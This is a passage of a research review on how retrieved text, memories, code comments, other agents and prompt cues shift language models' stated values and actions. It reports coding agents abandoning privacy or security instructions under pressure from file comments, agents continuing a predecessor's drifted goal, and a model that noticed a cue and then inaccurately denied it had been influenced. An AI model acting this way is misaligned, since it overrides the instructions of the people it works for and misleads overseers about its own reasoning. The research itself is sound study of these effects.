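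The Claude agent used different search terms depending on the priority in the prompt, and wrote all its reports from search results without opening a page. The OpenAI agent opened official documents, and its searches and sources did not differ detectably between priorities. Each agent had only six runs per prompt, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The agents also used different tools, so Sharma and Suchdev don't attribute the contrast to the models. Even so, checking only the citations would not reveal the choice that decided the ranking.

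### Answers and actions

After research, GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its answers but 9.9% of its actions. Actions may simply vary more from run to run, as Gemini's results suggest, so the gap doesn't establish that research changed the model's conduct but not its stated views. Gemini changed between 20% and 33% of its actions after reading each of the 14 works, from *The Prince* to a paper on wealth taxes, and a similar share after research. Because this rate depends so little on the text, it is probably mostly noise, either in how the model carries out the task or in how the second model judges it.

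Grok's actions are better evidence. Between 59% and 70% of them changed after it read four of the conservative works, compared with 10% to 23% after the progressive ones. The same four works also changed its ratings the most, so its actions seem to have shifted along with its stated views.

Geng and colleagues found a different pattern when a second model argued with the first. Two models discussed 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, starting from opposite positions. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and 40.6% of its actions after a debate, while Claude changed 24.9% and 40.0%. When only one model tried to persuade the other, answers mostly changed in the early rounds, but actions kept changing in later ones. An evaluator who stopped after two rounds could therefore estimate the final answers fairly well but underestimate the change in actions. These figures aren't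 directly comparable with those for reading, because Geng and colleagues picked cases on which the models disagreed.

The values a model states can differ from those it acts on, even without added context. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that found that the preferences models state differ substantially from those their choices reveal. *Mind the Gap* (2026) links this to a well-known finding about people and notes that researchers increasingly observe what models choose in detailed scenarios. Researchers who compare a model's stated answers before reading with its actions afterwards could therefore mistake an existing gap for a shift. To avoid this, they have to measure both stated answers and actions before and after reading, as Geng and colleagues did.

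What an agent sees can widen the gap between the values it describes and the choices it makes. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Telling the agents about the user's values steered their decisions, but they remained highly sensitive to whatever was prominent on the page. An agent shopping for someone who cares about the environment might describe that priority correctly and still pick the product displayed most prominently.

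Stored memories can have a similar effect. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "tool-drift" when a harmless but irrelevant remembered preference changes the details of a tool call. For example, a user's taste for luxury hotels might raise the budget an agent sets for a charity's office supplies. Under the rule for justified shifts, a memory irrelevant to the task should not affect what the agent does.

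### Pressure during a long task

Coding agents read files, some of which contain comments by earlier programmers. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents an instruction that favoured one of two competing values, such as privacy or the usefulness of data. In some runs, comments in the working files appealed to the other value. The agents tended to abandon instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected them. Violations of the instructions tended to become more common as an agent worked through its 12 tasks and its context grew.

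The effect of the comments therefore depended only partly on their direction. It was greatest when they agreed with values that the model's training had presumably strengthened, much as conservative books had most effect where a model still had conservative answers to adopt. The pattern varied between the three models, and one of them drifted away from privacy. Saebo and colleagues caution that they tested only three pairs of values in small, somewhat artificial projects. Some violations also increased without any comments, and a second check suggested that these were mistakes more than deliberate choices. Part of the increase over time may simply be due to a model losing track of its instructions.

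Arguments in the context may have less influence than a record of earlier actions. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated stock market in which an agent has to maximise profit while news and messages urge it to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in line with the goal − money against it) / total money

The score is 0 when all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 when none does. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted from that goal, while all the newer models tested stayed at practically zero.

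Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had both resisted the messages, but here they continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out.

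This supports the idea that models continue what they find in their context. The earlier steps contained little new evidence about which goal the user wanted, yet they changed the behaviour of models that had withstood 30 steps of pressure. The measure exaggerates the effect somewhat, because the new model also inherited the old investments. In a related test, some models put new money into profitable shares but failed to sell the environmental ones, which looks more like an incomplete correction than a change of priorities.

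Another test suffers less from this weakness because it measures only which of two goals an agent mostly follows. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to prioritize cutting emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to. The version of Claude that reasons before answering did much better. The influence of a model's own history seems to depend on the model, and sometimes on whether it reasons first.

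### Real coding sessions and current models

*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses 57 real coding sessions that programmers donated, instead of simulated work. It copies a session at some point, asks the copy an unrelated question and then discards the copy, so the question can't affect the rest of the session. The same model also gets meaningless filler that matches the session in length and number of turns, a control that the reading experiments lacked.

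One question was about the model's favourite programming language. After filler, a Claude model said it had no preference, but after a real session it chose Python. A judge model scored replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to an assistant's usual manner. Of the 23 models given the same session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after filler.

The shift appeared at the earliest checkpoint and did not grow steadily afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects, so the particular history mattered less than whether the model had been doing real work. Summarising the session to save space, as coding tools do when a context fills up, did not reliably reverse the shift.

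These results concern a model's willingness to express a preference more than the preference itself. This still matters for measuring values, because if an evaluator drops refusals and neutral replies, a long session could change which answers remain in the average even if the model's positions haven't changed. Filler may also add to the difference. Irrelevant documents made models refuse more often in an experiment on factual questions, so a model given pages of nonsense might be more guarded than usual.

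The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of sessions, the main judge's scores dropped by an average of 0.165 points, but scores from five different judges differed even on the direction of the effect. They were more consistent on which models shifted most. In an extension from September 2026, scores dropped by 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5, almost not at all for GPT-6, and by an amount in between for Claude Fable 5.1. Newer models are evidently not immune as a group, and results for one model are of little use in predicting another's.

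A reminder of about 78 tokens brought most models back to their usual manner. The reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, so a model that then denied having a favourite language may only have been following instructions. Tests with other inserted text suggested that the reminder works as a general reset and doesn't correct anything specific to the session.

### Agents that influence one another

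In a system with several agents, one agent's reply becomes part of another's input, much as a tool output does. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how far values spread between agents this way. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each of 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, an established psychology questionnaire. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (rejection of the value) to 10 (strong endorsement). Before answering, the agent under test saw answers from five other agents, some of which had prompts pushing them toward one end of the scale.

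Susceptibility is the slope β in

y = βx + c

where x is the average score of the other agents' answers, y is the score of the agent under test and c is a constant. The slope plays the same role as the sensitivity in the embedding experiment, with other agents in place of retrieved documents.

Average susceptibility ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. All five models therefore moved substantially toward the other agents' answers, although none simply matched their average. Some values shifted much less than others. Qwen3-8B gave fairly stable answers about widely shared values such as true friendship and self-discipline, but followed the other agents closely on values such as preserving one's public image.

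These differences grow when answers pass through several agents. If each layer passes on a share β of a shift, three layers pass on β³. With a susceptibility β of 0.28, about 2% of the original shift remains after three layers, compared with about 21% at 0.59 and 94% at 0.98. Liu and colleagues tested values at these three levels in a layered network, and shifts faded more for the less susceptible values. The formula doesn't fit every system, however. When they gave a value-laden instruction only to the planner in a three-agent writing team, its effect carried through to the final text almost undiminished.

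Qwen3-8B was also more susceptible when the other agents expressed the same value in varied ways than when their answers were nearly identical. This fits the updating account, under which five independent opinions should count for more than five copies of one. But telling the agent to be open to others' views usually raised susceptibility too, so deference could explain some of the influence.

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, found far more stability. They created about 1,200 simulated people from the World Values Survey, each with a background, a communication style and a position on two scales of cultural values. Pairs of these agents then discussed subjects such as the retirement age, and each agent carried a summary of its past discussions into the next. After an average of six conversations, only 1.9% of the agents running on GPT-4o had drifted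 from their initial values, compared with 3.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.4% for Gemma 4 E4B. On a more lenient measure, all three rates were below 2.5%.

This is good evidence that repeated conversation doesn't steadily wear down the values an agent expresses. But each agent had a written profile to return to and remembered a short summary instead of the whole exchange, which gave it some protection that an ordinary assistant lacks. The measure is also biased towards stability, because Atif and colleagues compared each agent's first two conversations with its complete history, which includes those two. Any shift within them would become part of the baseline, and the coding sessions suggest that early shifts are common.

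Although drift was low, more than half of the agents failed, by the strict measure, to express the values in their profiles in their first two conversations. In a smaller test with 82 agents, removing the personal background and leaving only the values raised GPT-4o's success rate from 44% to 71%, so much of the failure may come from other material in the prompt. Agents with a persuasive communication style were especially likely to depart from their profiles, perhaps because the instruction to persuade competed with the instruction to hold particular values.

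The changes also shifted the population as a whole. At the start, 10.3% of the profiles combined traditional values with an emphasis on economic and physical security. By the end, that combination appeared in 18.4% of the GPT-4o agents, 37.2% of the Gemini agents and 39.2% of the Gemma agents, and moderate positions had become rarer with all three models.

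## Experiments in which models move away from the context

Most of the shifts in the retrieval and agent experiments went toward the material, but few of those experiments looked for shifts away from it. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested for them by giving a model the same moral choice with no cue, with a cue favouring option A, and with a matching cue favouring option B. When a cue made the model choose the favoured option less often than it did with no cue, they called this a backfire.

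### Matched cues in opposite directions

In the main test, a triage task, a model chose which of two groups to save from death, such as three poor people or four rich ones. Other versions compared groups by age, gender, nationality (American or Nigerian) or handedness. The researchers used every combination of group sizes from one to ten, showed each pair in both orders and asked about each comparison eight times.

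Five of the seven kinds of cue were single sentences in the user's message. These mentioned a survey, a rumour about what people prefer, the user's own preference, how happy a certain choice would make the user, or what a thoughtful AI assistant would do. A role-play cue replaced the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) with a statement such as "You are a poor person." The last was a set of three worked examples in which the favoured group was saved even though it was smaller.

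Blandfort and colleagues also adapted two existing tests. They removed the "unknown" answer from BBQ, the stereotype test used in the retrieval experiments. A model then had to choose, for instance, whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, although the text gave no clue. DailyDilemmas describes everyday conflicts, such as whether to play an important football match with an injury. The cues in this test favoured a value, such as courage, instead of naming an option.

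The table averages results for five models, tested with and without written reasoning. The shifts are in percentage points and ignore direction.

| Test | Average shift with a cue | Average change when repeated without a cue | Share of significant shifts that backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 15.0 | 1.1 | 17.7% |
| BBQ | 17.7 | 1.7 | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas | 12.3 | 2.5 | 0.2% |

The cues clearly changed the answers, and models went along with the cue in more than four out of five significant shifts.

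Models with no detectable preference before a cue was added often responded more strongly to cues in one direction than the other. This happened in 44% of such conditions in the triage experiment and 39% of the 28 such conditions on BBQ. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast initially chose men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was a man changed nothing, but telling it that it was a woman led it to save the women 99% of the time.

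### When a backfire is not contrast

A backfire is measured against the answer without a cue, so it can occur even when the model responds to the cue's direction in the ordinary way. Suppose that f₀, f_A and f_B are the shares of answers choosing option B without a cue, with a cue for A and with a cue for B. The effect then has two parts:

directional part = (f_B − f_A) / 2

common part = (f_A + f_B) / 2 − f₀

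A positive directional part is called assimilation, and a negative one is called contrast. The common part is the change that both cues produce, regardless of which option each one favours.

The next table applies this to four results for GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, run without reasoning. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of answers in which the model chose the second option. The last two rows come from a smaller pilot with more realistic scenarios.

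| Choice and cue | No cue | Cue for first option | Cue for second option | Directional part | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old people; user's preference | 42 | 11 | 26 | +7.5 | −23.5 |
| Poor or rich people; worked examples | 15 | 40 | 48 | +4.0 | +29.0 |
| Patients arriving by private ambulance or on foot; chief doctor's preference | 47 | 88 | 81 | −3.5 | +37.5 |
| Visa applicants linked to an Islamic centre or a Christian parish; office's past practice | 89 | 98 | 11 | −43.5 | −34.5 |

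In the first row, a user's preference for saving old people made the model save them less often, which counts as a backfire. But the model still saved them more often than when the user preferred young people. So which group the user preferred had a small effect in the expected direction, and mentioning either preference had a much larger effect against old people. The pattern held across ten rewordings of the cue, so it wasn't caused by the specific wording.

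Only the visa case shows strong contrast. The model chose the parish's applicants 11% of the time when the prompt said the office had usually put them first, and 98% of the time when it said the office had usually favoured applicants from the Islamic centre. Contrast in this strict sense is probably rarer than the published backfire rates suggest, because those rates also include cases like those in the first two rows.

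The common part may come from a change in how the model decides. On questions about wealth, GPT-5.2 seems to weigh helping the poor against saving more lives. With reasoning switched on, adding a false sum to the prompt lowered its preference for the poor by about 11 points and raised its choice of the larger group from about 80% to 93%. A false sum contains no recommendation for either group, so comparison, correction or resistance to a recommendation can't explain this shift.

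### One model produced many of the backfires

Backfire rates varied enormously between models. The figures below are percentages of each model's significant shifts.

| Model | Triage, no reasoning | Triage, reasoning | BBQ, no reasoning | BBQ, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 26.7 | 72.7 | 40.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 30.4 | 11.5 | 8.7 | not tested |
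| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.0 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.0 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 2.1 |

These rates imply that GPT-5.2 produced about 35 of the 84 backfires on triage and about 35 of the 41 on BBQ. The total of 41 implies an overall BBQ rate of 11.9%, slightly above the headline figure. Without GPT-5.2, only about 2% of significant shifts on BBQ would have been backfires.

GPT-5.2 was also among the hardest models to move. On triage, its answers shifted by an average of 7 points, compared with 22 for DeepSeek. If contrast came from a general habit of judging one thing against another, the models should have differed less. Training models to resist pressure would explain the gap more easily, although the experiment didn't examine how the models were trained.

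The correction account doesn't easily explain the effect of reasoning. If it were right, models that reason before answering should correct more and sometimes overcorrect, but reasoning lowered every backfire rate that was above zero. Reasoning might have made the corrections more accurate, but then GPT-5.2's shifts should have become smaller. Instead, their average size on triage stayed at 7 points, and more of them followed the cue.

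Reasoning also more than tripled the effect of the worked examples on both triage and BBQ. In their written reasoning, models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. When DeepSeek was given examples favouring the rich, for instance, it inferred that it should put the rich first. This is assimilation based on a guess about the task, and it need not involve a new view of whose life matters more.

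### Cues that backfired most

The ranking of the cues changed from one test to the other, as these percentages of significant shifts show.

| Cue | Backfires on triage | Backfires on BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour about what people prefer | 37.5 | 21.2 |
| What a thoughtful assistant would do | 31.4 | 14.3 |
| Survey | 30.9 | 1.8 |
| User's preference | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| Worked examples | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| User's happiness | 8.1 | 20.7 |
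| Role-play | 5.0 | 27.8 |

The BBQ figure for role-play is based on only about five backfires, because that cue rarely had a significant effect. The difference for the survey cue is better supported. On triage, the survey reports that people would rather save one social group than another, which a model could easily treat as a prejudice to reject. On BBQ, it reports which answer respondents chose in similar scenarios, and a model forced to guess may take that as useful evidence.

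These results offer little support for comparison with a standard as an explanation. If it were right, the worked examples should have produced the most contrast, because they were the only cue that presented comparable cases, yet they backfired less than most other cues. However, the worked examples also included the decisions in those cases. In the experiment on refund requests, the decisions and the facts of past cases had opposite effects, which can't be separated in the worked examples.

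Models' written reasoning suggests that some backfires on triage came from concern about discrimination. In one case, a model saved nine Nigerians instead of ten Americans to avoid national bias. This fits the correction account, since the model identified a possible bias and compensated for it. It also fits trained resistance, because developers train assistants not to discriminate. The same kind of analysis for BBQ covers only DeepSeek with reasoning. That version had no significant backfires on the test, so the 196 answers classified as backfires are probably mostly ordinary answers that happened to go against the cue.

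DailyDilemmas helps to separate the two explanations. A sentence urging the model to put courage before patience is as obvious an attempt at influence as one urging it to save the rich, so a model that corrects for any influence it notices should react against both. A model trained to resist discrimination would have no reason to react against the first. The backfire rate was 0.2%, which favours trained resistance. This rate is calculated for each value across many dilemmas, so it could hide opposite changes in individual cases, but those were uncommon too. The cue made models abandon the option associated with the favoured value in only 3.8% of the cases where they had initially chosen it, and adopt that option in 24.7% of the cases where they had initially chosen the other.

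Other results also suggest that models resist particular conclusions. On BBQ questions about who had a negative trait, models chose the low-income person 68% of the time without a cue. A cue pointing to the high-income person lowered this to 49%, but a cue pointing to the low-income person raised it only to 71%. On triage, cues that went against a model's initial preference backfired twice as often as cues that supported it (26.1% vs. 13.1%). Adding a sentence to the prompt to make a biased model more moderate could therefore make it more extreme.

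Models can also resist a cue by refusing to answer, which distorts the measured preferences. When the user said that saving men would make them happy and the male group was larger, Llama without reasoning gave no valid answer 51% of the time. Blandfort and colleagues calculated its preferences from the remaining answers, which included fewer cases where the male group was larger. This could make the cue appear to backfire even if none of the valid answers had changed. Invalid answers were rare overall, so this affects only a few conditions.

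### What the models said about the cues

In a follow-up, Blandfort and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, both without reasoning, whether the prompt contained an attempt to influence their decision and whether it had succeeded. In 78% of the trials from conditions where the cue significantly backfired, the model identified the cue but said that it had not affected the choice. The model failed to notice the attempt in 0.1% of trials. GPT-5.2 accounted for 5,100 of these 5,200 trials, so the results mostly reflect that model.

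The researchers classified whole conditions as backfires and counted every sampled trial in them, so the 78% figure does not show that the model's self-report was false in 78% of cases. If a cue lowers the share of answers that save old people from 42% to 26%, it may have changed as few as 16 answers in 100. In the other 84, a report that the cue made no difference would be true.

On BBQ, GPT-5.2 denied that the cue had any effect in 75% of trials from conditions where the cue backfired, but in only 21% of trials from conditions where the model followed it. On triage, the figures were 83% and 69%. The model may judge whether a cue influenced it partly by checking whether its answer agrees with the cue, as an outside observer would. That method would miss any influence in the opposite direction.

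Deliberate correction should be easier for a model to report. DeepSeek acknowledged an effect in 92 of 100 backfire trials, although all of these came from a single condition. GPT-5.2 usually noticed the cue but did not report reacting to it, which looks more like a trained response than a deliberate correction.

### Earlier items as a standard

The clearest evidence for comparison with a standard comes from older models and a less emotional subject. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, the 2024 experiment on document relevance, models graded passages from 0 to 3 on how well they answered a query, such as how long a flea's life cycle is. The researchers took target passages that human assessors had graded 2 and placed them after passages that either all deserved a 3 or all deserved a 0. The model then graded the whole batch at once.

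Researchers ran 20 trials on each of ten topics with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. When four earlier passages preceded four target passages, all the models tended to give the targets lower grades if the earlier passages were excellent than if they were irrelevant. Scholer and colleagues had found the same effect, known as threshold priming, in human assessors, who apply a higher threshold after seeing good material.

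A changed standard explains this result better than it explains the triage backfires, because the batches contained no recommendation to resist and no obvious bias to correct. But the model had every passage in its input before it wrote its first grade, so it may have ranked the passages and spread its grades across the scale. That would lower the targets' grades next to excellent passages, whatever their order. The larger Llama 2 model also showed no significant difference on most topics with four earlier passages and eight targets, and it showed the opposite effect with eight of each. The result therefore depends on the model and the length of the batch, and the models' age is a further limitation.

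### A run of earlier verdicts

In the experiment where 12 models gave verdicts after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no", the direction of the shift was unclear. The average effect was −0.17 standard deviations, and the minus sign matters, because the score was

P(run's verdict | after the run) − P(run's verdict | no run)

By this formula, a positive score means assimilation and a negative score means contrast. After mostly "no" verdicts, the average score was −0.113, meaning that "no" became about 11 points less likely. After mostly "yes" verdicts, the average was +0.053, meaning that "yes" became about 5 points more likely, so "yes" became more common in both cases.

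A follow-up on code reviews supports this reading. Without a run, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 0.13, which rose after both kinds of run. Llama 3.2 3B behaved the same way. Splitting the main result as before gives a common shift of about 8 points toward "yes" and a directional part of about −3 points, which is a slight contrast. The two averages may cover slightly different items, so the small directional part is uncertain.

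The models may have learned how strict to be from the earlier verdicts, which were all accurate. Their later judgements tended to move closer to the experiment's answer key. They moved 5.5 points toward the run's verdict when that verdict was correct for the new item, and 11.6 points away from it when it was wrong. The answer key counted borderline items as "yes" for convenience, so this doesn't prove that the models became more accurate. But learning how strict to be could explain the general shift toward "yes" without any correction or resistance.

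Uncertain judgements shifted the most. The effect was −0.36 standard deviations where a model's answers had varied considerably without a run of earlier verdicts, and −0.15 where it had always given the same answer. In two small models, fifty unrelated factual questions had a much weaker effect than fifty mixed verdicts, so the effect of the verdicts was not only due to the longer conversation.

### A score from an earlier judge

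Many developers use one model to grade another's work, and an earlier grade may remain in the input when the work comes back for review. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the earlier grade influences the next one. This influence is called anchoring when the new grade moves toward the earlier one.

Eight models graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt contained no history, another said that the text was a revision, and a third also gave the attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was random but always below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text's quality, but the models were not told this.

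Adding the full history lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect.

The experiment included no high earlier scores, so what looks like assimilation toward a low score might instead be stricter grading of any previously rejected text, whatever its score. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt described the text as a revision, and to 4.36 when it also included an attempt number and an earlier score. Earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the model reacted more to the existence of a failing grade than to its value.

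When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new grade by about 0.27, as anchoring would predict. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on this summary. Telling the model to disregard the history removed the effect of the earlier score, but the history still lowered the average grade by 0.46, slightly more than the 0.43 without the instruction. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

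The warning worked better on 441 real business messages that people had labelled for compliance with the rules. The researchers took 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly and gave GPT-4.1 a wrong label, presented as the previous judgement. The model's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label.

Neither test showed a warning turning assimilation into contrast. The survey theory allows for a smaller shift after a warning, which is what happened with the messages. It also allows for more backfires, but they did not become more common. There was also little reason to expect trained resistance, since an earlier quality score is not a request to favour a social group.

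### How anchors act inside a model

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a number in the prompt influences a model's estimates, an effect called anchoring. Models answered 60 questions of the kind psychologists use, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, each followed by a request for an estimate. Another 40 questions came after an irrelevant number, such as the result of a slot machine. By the researchers' criteria, 22% to 61% of answers showed anchoring, depending on the model. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates.

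For the fjord type of question, the strength of the effect was

|(median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)|

Suppose the anchors are 1,000 and 2,500 and a model's median estimates are 1,200 and 1,800. The index is then 600/1,500, or 0.4. Because the index is an absolute value, it would also be 0.4 if the estimates were reversed and the higher anchor produced the lower estimate. Huang and colleagues used the absolute value because a few questions gave negative values, but this means their anchoring rates can include contrast.

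The researchers used causal tracing on Llama 3.1 8B to find where the anchor's influence arises. This method disrupts the model's processing of a prompt, restores selected activations and measures how much of the original answer returns. Across ten questions that had shown anchoring, restoring activations at the anchor's position mattered mainly in the early layers of the model's 32. Restoring them at the words describing the subject of the final question generally mattered at least as much.

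Huang and colleagues infer that anchoring is shallow and that further reasoning can dilute it. Their results are consistent with this, but information about the anchor might also have moved to later positions in the text by the middle layers. In that case, restoring values at the anchor's original position would have little effect even if the anchor still influenced the answer. Ten questions about quantities also can't show how a moral cue backfires. Generalising is difficult even for a single model. Llama 3.1 8B showed anchoring on 38% of the fjord type of question, but it was the only model whose grades did not clearly shift in the experiment with earlier scores.

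Making the model state a standard before answering reduced its overall anchoring rate from 34.7% to 24.7%. The same method barely changed the rate for Qwen2.5 7B, which went from 40.0% to 40.8%. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably correct anchoring, and in the grading experiment it increased the influence of the earlier score.

### From a user's message to a retrieved page

None of the cues in the direction-flipped audit came from a search or another tool. Five of the seven were in the user's message, and Blandfort and colleagues leave retrieved evidence to future work. Applying their backfire rates to retrieved documents is therefore an inference, and the rates for documents could plausibly be higher or lower.

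A sentence such as "I would prefer to save the rich" puts social pressure on the model. A retrieved article reporting that most people would save the rich is less likely to look like a request, so a model trained to resist users' pressure might accept it more readily. This would fit the retrieval experiments, where answers usually moved toward the documents. But developers also train models to distrust instructions in retrieved text. If an article reads like an instruction to favour one group, that training could make the model more likely to move away from the article's position.

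The visa scenario comes closest to a retrieved record, because its cue described an office's past decisions. GPT-5.2 moved sharply away from those decisions, whereas DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed past decisions on refund requests. The difference could come from the models or from the subject, since following a precedent that favours a religious group is discrimination, while following one about refunds is ordinary consistency. A retrieval test could give the same model both kinds of precedent and reverse the direction of each.

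The threshold-priming experiment is a better guide than the audit to contrast that arises through comparison. For example, a system that retrieves descriptions of several outstanding charities might rate a local one lower, provided the descriptions contain no ratings the system could copy.

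## Questionnaires and forced choices put to models

To show that a document shifted a model's values, a researcher has to know what the model would have answered without it. Researchers usually establish this baseline with a questionnaire or a series of forced choices. They disagree about whether the answers describe a lasting property of the model or only its reaction to one way of asking.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that models have lasting values. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had 23 models choose one outcome from each pair by answering only "A" or "B". They showed each pair in both orders and usually repeated each question ten times.

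### One ranking for many choices

A utility is a number that expresses how much someone values an outcome. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to each model's choices and allowed for some random variation. In their model, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%. A difference as large as the square root gives 84%.

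A good fit means that a single ranking accounts for the choices. No set of numbers could reproduce the choices of a model that preferred a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. If models chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all such trios would form a circle like this, but for the largest models fewer than 1% did. The fit also improved as models became more capable. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. (As the title indicates, such preferences can still fail to motivate a model's behaviour.)

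Mazeika and colleagues then checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini depended on how the choices were presented. They translated the choices into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. They also placed the choices after long logs of software repairs. The utilities from all these versions correlated strongly with one another.

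Of these checks, the one with software logs is the closest to a tool output, and its result suggests that a large amount of text unrelated to the outcomes need not change how a model ranks them. But a search about a car ban returns text that is relevant to the question.

Some of the most striking claims in *Utility Engineering* also depend on the distances between fitted utilities, not only on their order. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from these distances, without asking the model about the trade directly, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The distances could change even if the order of the outcomes stayed the same.

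### Choosing "A" both times

Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. GPT-4o answered "A" when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, and "A" again when the two swapped places. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both.

When a model chooses "A" in both orders of the options, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as its way of expressing indifference without a neutral option. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference, which improved the fit of the utilities for a wide range of models. This supports their decision to average, but it doesn't establish that choosing "A" expresses indifference, because a simple bias toward "A" that determines the answer whenever the preference is weak would produce the same pattern.

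Testing more closely spaced prices could help separate the two explanations. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $4,000. If "always A" meant indifference, the car would be worth both $3,000 and $4,000 to the model, even though it presumably prefers the larger sum. A bias toward the letter A would easily explain both results, since the bias only has to outweigh a weak preference at each price.

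### Making one option better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested coherence by improving one of the two outcomes in a choice in small steps. They turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into series of seven versions, ordered from least to most desirable. An outcome about an endangered animal, for example, might range from near-extinction to full recovery. They then had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 other outcomes.

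If a model values the improvement, its probability of choosing the outcome should never fall from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the sequences met this condition. When the models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, but their choices between those versions and other outcomes did not consistently reflect that ranking.

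The condition is strict, because a single small dip makes the whole sequence fail. Seven different values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so 59.5% is also far from chance. The most extreme result, 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5, is hard to compare with the rest because Ajayi and colleagues took that model's probabilities directly instead of counting its answers, so even a tiny dip would show up.

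A flat sequence also passes, so a model that ignores the improvement can look as coherent as one that responds to it perfectly. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices showed a reliable trend along the ladder in only 58% of sequences. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning showed a reliable trend in 86% of sequences but scored only 25.3%.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with reasoning (74.3% against 58.6%) and without it (54.1% against 41.3%). Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

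Pass rates also depended heavily on subject matter. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 38% on personal freedom and 40% on religion. This is a problem for measuring political values, because the baseline is least reliable on contested subjects.

### The same choices inside a writing task

AI systems usually choose between outcomes in the course of writing something for a user. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the kind of writing affects these choices. They gave five models the same choices under a neutral prompt and as part of four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a vlog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering "A" or "B". They made more than 1.2 million choices across two experiments.

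In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes", and two, democracy and life expectancy, were factual. Five models, six traits and ten possible pairs of contexts gave 300 comparisons between contexts. The choices differed significantly in 111 of them (37%), compared with about 15 expected by chance.

In the other experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes involving human lives, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own future. Trhlik and colleagues fitted utilities separately for each context. The table shows how much each model's results depended on the context.

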